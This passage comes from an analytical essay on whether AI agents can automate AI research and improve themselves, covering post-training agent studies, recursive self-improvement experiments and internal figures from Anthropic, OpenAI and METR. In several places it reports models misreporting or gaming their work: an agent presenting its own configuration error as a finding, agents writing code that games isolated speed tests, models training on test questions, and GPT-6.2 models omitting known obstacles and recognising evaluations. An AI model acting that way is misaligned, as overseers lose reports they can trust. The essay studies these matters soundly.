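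Lim and colleagues then tried to find out what the agents lacked. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a journal for its experiments, a library of training advice, and a second agent that diagnosed problems and suggested what to do. They ran each setup three times on each of three tests, using a small base model. The table shows how much the agent closed the gap between the base model and the version post-trained by the model's maker.

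| Setup | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Plain agent | 48.6% |
| All three aids | 75.1% |
| Without the journal | 65.5% |
| Without the library | 66.6% |
| Without the diagnosing agent | 56.8% |

This is the clearest evidence among these studies that an agent's own record is useful. Without the journal, the agent scored 12.6 points lower on programming but only 2.8 points lower on school mathematics, a difference small enough to be noise.

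The aids improved execution but not strategy. The main agent followed all 22 of the diagnosing agent's suggestions about execution and none of its 21 suggestions about strategy. On the programming test, the journal recorded that training on example answers had stopped helping, and the diagnosing agent repeatedly recommended reinforcement learning. The main agent wrote the code for it but never ran it, and instead trained 14 versions in a row with the old approach.

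Human advice at the start did not stop the agent from sticking to one plan. When a reviewer persuaded it to put most of its effort into reinforcement learning for competition mathematics, it carried out the new plan competently but then stuck to that plan instead of its original one. It even repeated attempts that its journal listed as failures.

Advice given partway through a run worked better. For each of three tests, Lim and colleagues took one partly completed run, told the agent to switch to a specific alternative, and compared the result with what the agent had originally achieved in the remaining time. Switching raised the score on all three tests, by up to 17.4 points. When they asked the agent to reconsider its strategy without naming an alternative, it decided to keep its current one every time.

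The researchers chose the moment and the alternative, so the comparison shows that a better option existed but not that agents should generally switch more often. It also covers only three runs and an older model. Lim and colleagues had tried newer ones, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, but these models either produced results that varied too much between runs or trained on test questions.

The agents in Athanor ran on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and had ten times as much time. They moved from training on example answers to reinforcement learning, then to averaging models, and then to training models on their own best answers. So newer agents can change their training algorithm when they have enough time, although the starter code already included the first three methods.

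The agents were much less willing to change their data. At hour 36, one agent noticed that every model the team had trained on examples depended on the same public dataset, and it started again from the base model with different data. The new models stayed near 55, while the team's best was near 62, and the agent gave up on them after one round of experiments. But the better model had benefited from a day and a half of work by four agents, and no experiment compared two datasets with everything else the same. Another agent noted that some of the supposedly correct answers in its data looked like noise and planned a filter to remove them, but never ran it.

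A harness can make agents change strategy more often. TrainExplorer, which chooses from its list of strategies before each run, changed its training objective or data source in 37.5 per cent of steps, compared with 9.5 per cent for Claude Code on the same tasks. In one competition-mathematics comparison, Claude Code stopped improving after five hours, while TrainExplorer's best score rose from 13 to 33 per cent in the second half of the run. That gain is only six questions out of 30, so it may be partly due to luck.

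A harness can repeat old mistakes even when it has more time. In a 100-hour run of ImproveAnyTask, training on a narrow set of examples lowered the model's instruction-following score. The agent went back and mixed such examples into broader data, which helped. But it later trained the model on another narrow set, and the score fell again, from 85.2 to 83.0 per cent.

### Research at Epoch AI

All of these systems had a test score that showed whether a change had worked. Much research has no such score, including some of Epoch AI's. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. It judged the output by the standards it applies to its employees.

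Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. The models may have met the easier requirements, so they would not necessarily be able to do 65 per cent of the work. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but were worse at turning them into experiments that someone could run.

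One pilot experiment produced a real version of the packing mistake. GPT-6 Astra was testing other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It recorded these failures accurately but reported them as a key finding about what the models could do, when its own setting had caused them. Anyone who planned the next experiment from that finding would have been studying a weakness that might not exist.

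*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers six newer models. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two scored about the same on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. Models that look similar on benchmarks may therefore differ a lot in how well they interpret research.

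In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. That preference is especially a problem for an agent that has to learn from its own experiments, because reviewing its work may only confirm its first interpretation. The trial covers a few tasks at one organisation, and none involved improving a model through repeated training. But it suggests that sticking with a first attempt is not limited to post-training or to the older models that Lim and colleagues studied.

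### The weakest operation

Changing the method looks like the weakest of the four operations in agents that work without outside help. Lim and colleagues' agent rejected every suggestion to change strategy, even though it had recorded that its approach had stopped working and another agent had told it what to try. Agents sometimes find causes on their own, as they did with the loops. Generalising might be weaker still, but there is too little evidence to say.

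Changing the method may also be the easiest operation to fix. Lim and colleagues propose that after every evaluation, a harness should make the agent choose whether to continue or switch strategy. They also suggest copying a partly completed run, continuing one copy and switching strategy in the other, then training agents on which choice did better. This would give a research decision a score, although each example would require two training runs.

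If such fixes work, finding the cause of a result would become the main obstacle. An agent that readily changes its method can do more damage after learning a false lesson than one that rarely does. In the packing example, the agent changed its method at once and gave up the data that would have raised its score. Checking causes thoroughly also takes compute. With five changes in a recipe, testing each one alone takes five runs, but testing every combination takes 32. An experienced researcher might avoid most of those runs by reading a few training examples and noticing that their endings were missing.

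## Whether an improved system is better at finding the next improvement

The agents in the post-training experiments made other models better, but nothing about the agents themselves changed except their notes. For AI research to speed itself up, the improvements have to make the system doing the research better at finding further improvements.

### Three claims and a series

Papers on recursive self-improvement make claims of very different strength.

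| Claim | What a study has to show |
|---|---|
| Repeated optimisation | After many rounds of changes, the best result beats the starting point |
| Accumulation | Later rounds build on what earlier rounds achieved, and the gains hold up on tests that played no part in selecting them |
| A better improver | From the same starting point and with the same resources, the improved system produces larger gains than the original |

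A system can get better at its job without getting better at improving itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to write better poetry but does not become better at editing its own code. An agent that learns to program might become better at editing its code, but its score is an unreliable guide to how well it will improve itself. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the agents with the best scores do not always have the best descendants.

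*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for systems that revise the rule they use to improve themselves and then use the revised rule. Older methods such as meta-learning, in which a program learns from many tasks how to learn new ones faster, keep that rule fixed.

How good an improved system is at finding the next improvement strongly affects the total gain. Suppose the first round raises a score by 10 points and each later round adds *r* times as many points as the one before. With *r* = 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total approaches 20. For any *r* below 1, the total approaches 10 / (1 − *r*), but if *r* is 1 or more, it grows without limit.

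| *r* | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 41.0 | 65.1 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 61.1 | 159.4 | No limit |

Improvements usually get harder to find as the easy ones run out. This lowers *r*, the ratio of each round's gain to the previous round's, as does a shortage of compute. *r* rises if the system gets better at finding improvements. Suppose the first round gains 10, and each later round would gain 60 per cent as much as the one before if the system's ability to find improvements stayed the same. The total gain would then level off at 25. If each round also makes the system 20 per cent more effective at finding improvements, *r* is 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, and the total levels off at about 36. To keep the gains from shrinking, each round would have to make the system about 67 per cent more effective.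 An experiment could therefore show that a system had become better at finding improvements without giving any reason to expect runaway growth.

### Gains that accumulate

AIDE², a system from Weco AI, provides good evidence that improvements accumulate. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an inner agent that works on research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target score, and an outer agent that rewrites the inner agent's harness. The outer agent tests each new version on a fixed budget and keeps it only if it beats the best version so far on data the inner agent never sees.

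The outer agent ran unattended for eight days, proposing 99 rewrites and keeping seven. The inner agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two repeat runs also produced improvements, with the outer agent keeping two rewrites in one and four in the other.

The best of 99 noisy grades will tend to be too high, so Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on four outside benchmarks.

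| Benchmark | Original agent | Final agent | Engineers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Research codebases | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Weather forecasting | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The gains over the original agent are convincing, although weather forecasting is a single task with three runs. The lead over the engineers' agent on research codebases is well within the noise. The version from step 47 did about as well as the final one on everything except programming contests, so the second half of the run added little elsewhere.

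The rewrites fixed problems familiar to anyone who builds agents. The original agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, whereas the final one switched between five strategies and regularly tried a new strategy on the best solution so far. It also read a short summary of past attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter and let it do more with the same budget.

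These gains accumulated because each version the outer agent kept became the starting point for the next rewrite. But the outer agent did all the editing and never changed during the run, so the run does not show whether the improved agents were better at finding further improvements.

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) at Amazon had agents post-train a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model for a public logic-puzzle competition. In each of four rounds, eight agents tried different changes to the training recipe. Another agent then rewrote the search policy carried into the next round, a document that listed the best settings so far, the ideas to try next and the dead ends to avoid. Nobody intervened after the campaign started. The final model scored 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and ranked eighth of about 4,000.

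In the final design, every round started from the same base model and human-checked code, so only changes to the search policy accumulated. Shi and colleagues had first tried specialised agents that built on each other's unfinished work, but accidental differences piled up along with the intended changes.

A better search policy would make the system better at finding improvements. However, nobody reran the fourth round with the third round's policy, so the last gain might have come from the new policy or from eight more attempts. The model being trained did none of the research. The agents saw their leaderboard scores after each round and used them to decide what to do next, so the leaderboard was not a truly held-out test. There was only one campaign, and its last two rounds added only one point each.

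### Harnesses, weights and training algorithms

AIDE² changed a harness, while the Amazon agents changed a model's weights. A new harness takes effect at once, and people can read and undo it. But it mostly helps a model use abilities it already has, so extra attempts won't help with a problem the model never solves. If the model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, a harness that allows ten attempts and can recognise a correct answer will solve it 65 per cent of the time.

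*Dalek* (2026) cites a study in which automatically improved harnesses did not consistently beat letting the model do more work on each problem with the same budget. It also describes STOP, an early system that rewrote its own improvement program. STOP's results improved over successive rounds with GPT-4 but got worse with weaker models.

Training can give a model abilities that no harness could, and the model keeps them in any harness. But training costs more, it can damage other skills, and a company has to repeat it for the next base model. In *MetaRSI / RSI2*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared training with harness changes on a 35-billion-parameter model that played every role in its own improvement. With equal budgets, changing only the harness raised the model's average on four tests by 6.6 points, and changing only the weights raised it by 3.9. Combining both with new training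 data, in an order the system chose itself, raised it by 10.9 points. Tan and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, so the comparison may understate what full training can do.

A better training algorithm benefits every model that a company trains with it, including the one that will run the company's next research agents. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes of this kind to the design or training of a small language model. Another model writes the code for each change, and the small model is then trained from scratch to see whether the change helped.

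Reinforcement learning needs a score for every proposal. Lin and colleagues estimate that running all the experiments would have taken more than a million GPU-hours and cost over $16 million. So they had GPT-6 Sol predict the results, using records of real experiments as a guide. With 200 real experiments, the project cost about $56,000.

They then tested the proposer on 60 new situations, each consisting of a training recipe and the results of any earlier experiments on it. The share of its proposals that made the small model worse was 70 per cent before the proposer was trained and 39 per cent afterwards. The trained proposer's average gain was more than twice GPT-6 Sol's, and it was also larger on a family of models left out of its training. But the trained proposer beat GPT-6 Sol in only 34 of the 60 situations, and in only 31 when GPT-6 Sol could read 300 experimental records. Much of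 its higher average must therefore come from large gains in a minority of situations.

This shows that a model can learn to be a better improver, but people designed the training and ran it once. The small models it improved did no research. For each system to help produce a better one, the proposer's ideas would have to be used to train its successor, and the successor would have to propose better ideas.

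### The original improver against the improved one

Srikanth and colleagues tested whether their improved agent was also better at making improvements. They gave the outer agent's job to the version from step 47 and compared it with the engineers' agent, which had done that job in the main run. Both started from the same inner agent and completed three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent.

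The improved agent seemed to get there sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive and say that enough further runs would cost too much. They did not test the original inner agent in the outer role, so the improved agent may be a much better improver than the original and still only equal an agent with two years of engineering behind it.

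Zhang and colleagues found clearer evidence with hyperagents, programs in which one part does a task and another part rewrites the whole program, including itself. The underlying language model never changes. The hyperagents first developed on two tasks, predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. Zhang and colleagues then moved them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and stopped the rewriting part from changing.

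In 50 attempts, the original improver typically made no progress on the new task, while the transferred ones made a lot. Nearly all the benefit came from the part that does the rewriting, which had acquired features such as a memory and a record of past performance. So the hyperagents had become better at making improvements, and this skill carried over to another subject.

However, the original improver was easy to beat. Zhang and colleagues had deliberately kept it simple, and the original agent scored zero on the new task because it did not give its answers in the required format. On predicting acceptances, the self-rewriting system scored 0.71, compared with 0.59 for an older system whose improvement instructions people had tailored to the task, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

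Tan and colleagues made the most direct comparison. After a first round that added 10.9 points, they continued from the resulting system in two branches. One kept the original improver. In the other, an agent rewrote the improver's instructions after each round, based on what had worked. Both branches had the same budget per round, and the results are averages over five runs.

| | Original improver | Rewritten improver |
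|---|---|---|
| Gain in round 1 (shared) | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Gain in round 2 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Gain in round 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Total after five rounds | 20.7 | 26.2 |

The rewritten improver was better in round 2, when both branches started from the same system. But the gains shrank in both branches. On average, *r* was about 0.5 with the original improver and 0.6 with the rewritten one. At those rates, the totals would level off at about 21 and 28 points.

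The comparison has some weaknesses. The system worked on the same four tests in every round, so the rewritten instructions may contain lessons about those tests more than about improvement in general. The rewriting also had a separate budget, so the better branch used more resources overall. And the top-level agent, which rewrote the instructions, never changed.

Gains can also shrink because few questions on a test are left to get right. Tan and colleagues had six leading models improve their own harnesses on a test of command-line work. The average score started at 80.0 and rose by 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points over three rounds. The share of remaining failures that the models eliminated also fell, from 37 per cent to 22 and then 12. The limit of 100 therefore does not fully explain the slowdown, although the last failures are probably the hardest to fix.

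### Judges that a system can alter or fool

A system that can influence its own score may appear to keep improving after it has almost stopped. Suppose the true gains in three rounds are 10, 5 and 2.5 points, but the marking becomes 5 points more lenient in the second round and another 7.5 in the third. The recorded gain is then 10 points in every round, so *r* appears to be 1.

This can happen even if nobody changes the judge. Lin and colleagues also trained a version of their proposer with a predictor that never received results beyond the first 100 experiments. Early in training, this predictor correctly picked the better of two proposals 72 per cent of the time. By the end, it was right only 37 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. It wrongly predicted that one change would help a small model called NanoChat, and by the middle of training that change made up 79 per cent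 of the proposals for NanoChat. In the main version, Lin and colleagues regularly ran the highest-rated proposals as experiments and gave the predictor the results. The change's share of proposals fell to 8 per cent, and the predictor stayed better than chance.

The Amazon agents had a similar problem with their internal test.

| Round | Internal test | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
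| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Changes found in round 3 greatly raised scores on the internal test's equation puzzles but hardly helped on the leaderboard. The agent in charge of the search policy then asked for changes that might lower the internal score and raise the leaderboard score. In round 4, the internal score fell and the leaderboard score rose. Shi and colleagues see this as a discovery about the research process itself. The July 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* calls it the first practical sign that such systems might escape a misleading evaluation.

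That reading gives the agents a little too much credit. People had written rules, which the agents could not change, that made the leaderboard authoritative and a gap between the two scores a warning sign. The agents applied those rules well, but with only the internal test, they would have had good reason to think round 3 was their best.

In AIDE², the final agent patched one task's scoring script, which had crashed whenever a single test case failed. The fix was sensible, but some of the rise in the agent's score may have come from it rather than from better research. The four outside benchmarks do not have this problem.

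Srikanth and colleagues also checked whether selecting agents by score had made them more likely to cheat. They counted how often an agent wrote chip code that ran faster in an isolated test without making real training correspondingly faster. The rate fell from 55 per cent (21 of 38 cases) for the original agent to 32 per cent (12 of 38) for the final one. So selection by score does not necessarily make cheating worse, at least when the choice of which agents to keep is based on a private test.

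Tan and colleagues kept the final tests and the rules for accepting a new version out of reach of every agent. This stops agents from editing the tests or rules, though they may still find ways to game them. It also limits self-improvement to work that has a reliable automatic check. Of 45 self-improving systems they reviewed, 69 per cent relied on an automatic check that takes almost no computing power, such as running tests or comparing an answer with a key.

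The July survey, which covers 1,250 papers, found that self-improvement works best with checks that are hard to fool. Proof checkers are the most reliable, followed by software tests, then AI judges, and finally a model's confidence in its own answers. In one experiment the survey describes, models criticised their own work for ten rounds without outside information, and the amount that changed from one round to the next fell by 55 per cent. A single outside check in the third round got the models making progress again.

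### A direct test

A second survey called *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, published in September 2026, concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. It finds no proof that self-improvement can reliably accelerate. Liu, Feng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in November. The surveys discuss many of the same systems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they relied on separate experiments.

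A direct test would freeze an original improver and a descendant produced by several rounds of self-improvement. Each would then work on a copy of the same system, one that neither had seen before, with new tasks and the same budget. Liu, Feng and colleagues point out that giving both improvers the same number of attempts is not enough, since one may use far more resources on each attempt. The final tests would have to be inaccessible to both improvers. The cost of producing the descendant should be reported separately, because a slightly better improver may not justify a very high cost.

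An improved system might be better at finding the next improvement because it has learned how to improve systems or because it has collected useful facts about particular failures. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes a control to distinguish these explanations, in which the improver keeps its revised procedure but loses the knowledge it gained from earlier repairs. If the improver loses its advantage too, that advantage came from the knowledge.

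One comparison would show whether the descendant was a better improver, but not whether the advantage would keep growing. To learn that, researchers would have to test several generations the same way. If the second generation gained 20 per cent more than the first from the same start, and the third only 5 per cent more than the second, the advantage would be shrinking even though each generation was a better improver than the last.

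Such tests need many runs. If the descendant's true advantage is as large as the typical variation between identical runs, an experiment needs about 16 runs of each improver to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If the advantage is half as large, the experiment needs about 63 runs of each, whereas Srikanth and colleagues had three. At the pace of their main run, a 50-step run takes about four days, so 16 runs of each improver (32 in total) would take about 130 days one after another, or four days with 32 times the computing power.

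For AI companies, the most important version of this test would compare models instead of harnesses. PostTrainBench comes close. Newer models post-train small models better than older ones did, which suggests that stronger models are also better at improving other models. But people helped build those newer models, so the benchmark can't show how much of the progress AI would have made alone. To find out, a lab could have a model train its own successor, then have both try to improve a third model.

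This would be extremely expensive with the largest models, and the smallest are too weak to do research. A mid-sized model might be enough, since the one Tan and colleagues used could already diagnose its own failures, create its own training data and choose what to change next.

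## What records from inside AI companies show

AI companies constantly train new models and log the work, so they already have evidence that would be very expensive for an outside laboratory to produce. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing some of it.

Most of the figures measure execution, such as how much code agents write. A few concern judgement, meaning who chooses the experiments and interprets the results, and a few measure progress, meaning how quickly new models improve. Execution can increase greatly while the other two stay the same. In the mathematics case, agents could have built ten times as many filtered datasets while a person still chose every ablation. If that person had chosen badly, the recipe would have been no better.

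### Who leads the work at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic released an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index alongside measurements of how well Anthropic oversees its agents and how it divides its compute.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, including 378 at the finest. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grade.

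In August, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work (AL4), up from less than 1 per cent in February. It was at least a collaborator (AL3 or above) in more than 90 per cent of the work, so in roughly two-thirds it did a great deal under a person's direction. It did none of the work fully autonomously (AL5).

This figure is more direct evidence about judgement than the others, because an agent at AL4 picks the experiments. But an agent can lead a task without producing any insight. For example, Claude led the search for the setting that crashed Anthropic's training jobs, and found it by trying settings one at a time.

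The share of work Claude leads also depends on how much each task counts. Suppose a project consists of nine routine diagnoses and one decision about the pretraining recipe, and Claude leads three of the diagnoses. Claude then leads 30 per cent of the tasks. But if the decision accounts for half the project's value and the diagnoses share the other half equally, Claude leads about 17 per cent of the project by value.

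A Claude model graded Claude's part in the work, which is a reason for caution. However, a judge that was too generous should also have found more than 1 per cent in February, so generosity alone is unlikely to explain the rise. It is more likely to have affected the level, since the judge has to guess from old messages whether a person chose an experiment or merely approved it. Anthropic plans to publish the measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). A change in the index would be more informative than any single value, provided that the judge and the instructions stayed the same.

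### Code and productivity at Anthropic

Anthropic's figures on code show a much larger change. In May 2026, Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) reports, from a securities filing, that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of code contributions in September and that code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

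Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Taken at face value, the newer figure would mean that output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. Nothing else suggests that research sped up that much over the summer, and the company may have counted differently.

Even the May figures seem inconsistent with each other. If engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80 per cent of it, the other 20 per cent is still 1.6 times an engineer's entire 2024 output. Yet one employee had not written any code for about five months. Anthropic says that it can't attribute every line Claude writes to Claude, and that the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically. Some of the growth is therefore not anyone's deliberate work.

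AI also makes it easy to write code that nobody would otherwise have written. Redwood Research argued that even if AI writes 90 per cent of the code, engineers probably become less than twice as productive, because much of that code has very little value. Some of the extra code is clearly useful. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not have happened without Claude, so the fixes did not save the company four years of work on its models.

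In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams to compare their output with Claude Mythos Preview to what they would produce without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and earlier METR research found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

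METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on an earlier staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) thought that survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. A sample of 130 removes much of the first problem but doesn't help with the others, because if everyone misjudges their own speed in the same direction, asking more people makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

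Anthropic also tracks how often Claude completes a coding session without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude had to find its own method on these tasks, so the figure reflects some judgement as well as execution. But the engineer still supplied the goal. Another Claude decided from the session whether the work had succeeded, so a wrong diagnosis that nobody noticed until weeks later could have counted as a success.

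### Agents at OpenAI

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day. The total includes agents working in parallel and the subagents they launch. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

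An agent's running time is a poor measure of how much research it does. In the Athanor campaign, agents spent 87 per cent of their time waiting for jobs to finish. If OpenAI's figure includes waiting and its agents wait as much, 24.8 agent-hours contain only about three hours of activity. Two agents pursuing the same bad idea also count twice as much as one pursuing a good idea. OpenAI has a commercial reason to like the figure, which it used again in an essay about how much more work its customers could afford to do with AI.

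Spending is clearer evidence that researchers find the agents useful. The median researcher used over $600 of model output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used over $7,000. However, researchers don't pay these prices themselves, and "researcher" here includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

Some of the best evidence in OpenAI's account comes from requests for help. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over those requests. This evidence doesn't depend on AI grading. Researchers presumably asked for less help because agents solved their problems, so the decline is good evidence that agents can do the troubleshooting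 part of execution.

OpenAI also says that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. The number rose as use of agents increased, but OpenAI's compute also grew a lot over the same period, and more chips would allow more experiments even without better agents.

OpenAI's researchers seem to have had plenty of experiments waiting for chips in August, when new security rules restricted work on Astra, the company's most capable class of model. Within a week, the chips allocated to Astra in one set of training workloads fell by 59.2 per cent. Those allocated to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the loss, so total use fell by only about 2 per cent. Researchers quickly found other uses for most of the chips, as they would if compute were limiting the number of experiments. But the figures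 do not show whether the replacement experiments were as useful as the original ones.

OpenAI's evidence on judgement comes from sorting the text its coding agents write into the phases of Epoch AI's task list. Every kind of work grew between January and August, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total.

But the amount of text is a misleading measure of planning. In the mathematics case, the decision to "leave out the shortest conversations, and compare with leaving out the same number at random" takes one sentence, while the script that carries it out might run to hundreds of lines. The share of planning text could therefore stay tiny even if agents took over most of the planning.

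How often people intervene is more informative. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Results are probably hardest to interpret on those tasks, so the published success rates may be higher than the agents' success rate on research that requires insight.

### What OpenAI concluded about GPT-6.2

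OpenAI tests new models for their ability to improve AI. In the GPT-6.2 system card, the safety document it published with the models in November 2026, the company concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol does not. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra is its first externally released model to meet the threshold.

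The thresholds come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next threshold, Critical, requires fully automated AI research. A model would reach it either by being a superhuman research scientist or by speeding up progress so that a generation's worth takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

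By those definitions, Astra's rating is mainly about its ability to build and run experiments, which an engineering assistant can do very well without knowing which ones to run. The Critical threshold is about judgement or progress, and OpenAI did not say Astra had reached it.

OpenAI also found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This matters a great deal in the research loop because an agent that trains a model with a faulty script, notices the fault and does not mention it will pass on a false conclusion, however good its engineering is. Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, so it may behave differently in evaluations than in a real project.

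### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closer to measuring progress. Its main figure uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

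The estimate relies partly on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could also fit an otherwise steady pace with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. Adding the unreleased models makes that interpretation much harder to defend.

METR suggests two possible reasons its estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes every company's models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or other companies may tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Anthropic's models are also approaching the maximum score on the benchmarks.

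A doubling does not by itself prove that AI did the research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI agents could do very little research then. METR compares the recent pace with a period mostly after that acceleration, so its baseline already reflects the faster progress that came with reasoning models. But the 2024 acceleration shows that a good idea and a shift of resources can double the pace without automated researchers.

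METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. It reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

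If METR is right on both points, Anthropic is getting a large speed-up while people still make the most important decisions. That counts against the view that faster researchers bring little benefit when compute is limited. Experienced judgement could still be necessary, because agents can speed up research a great deal by testing people's ideas sooner.

Anthropic's public estimate was more cautious than what it told METR. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than double. A private version gave a central estimate just below double. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly already be more than double. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from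 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic has reason to exaggerate its estimates to look advanced, but it has also promised safeguards above a certain speed, which gives it reason to keep its estimates below that speed. It therefore isn't safe to assume that the estimates are too high.

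### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which Pachocki published as log-perplexity, is the most direct published measure of progress in one part of AI research. To measure loss, OpenAI has the model read a passage and, at each point, give a probability to every possible next piece of text. The loss at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that came next.

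Suppose a model gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 to the three pieces of a line of code that actually come next. The losses are about 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, which average 0.80. Perplexity is *e* raised to this average, here about 2.2, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely pieces each time.

The text in OpenAI's test is the company's own code, which the models had not seen in training. Scoring a prediction requires no judgment about whether an answer is good. Companies have used loss for years to compare training recipes, and it changes smoothly, while a benchmark score may stay at zero and then jump.

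The sevenfold acceleration that METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated for 2026 is surprising because the usual scaling laws predict a slowdown. These laws describe how loss falls as training grows. In a simple version, some loss is unavoidable, and each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed share of the rest. If the loss starts at 0.90, with 0.50 unavoidable, and that share is a fifth, the loss falls to 0.82, then 0.756, then 0.705. The gains shrink from 0.08 to 0.064 to 0.051. For the loss to fall faster, compute has to grow much faster than before, or something else has to improve.

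Several explanations would produce the same curve.

| Explanation | What else should be true |
|---|---|
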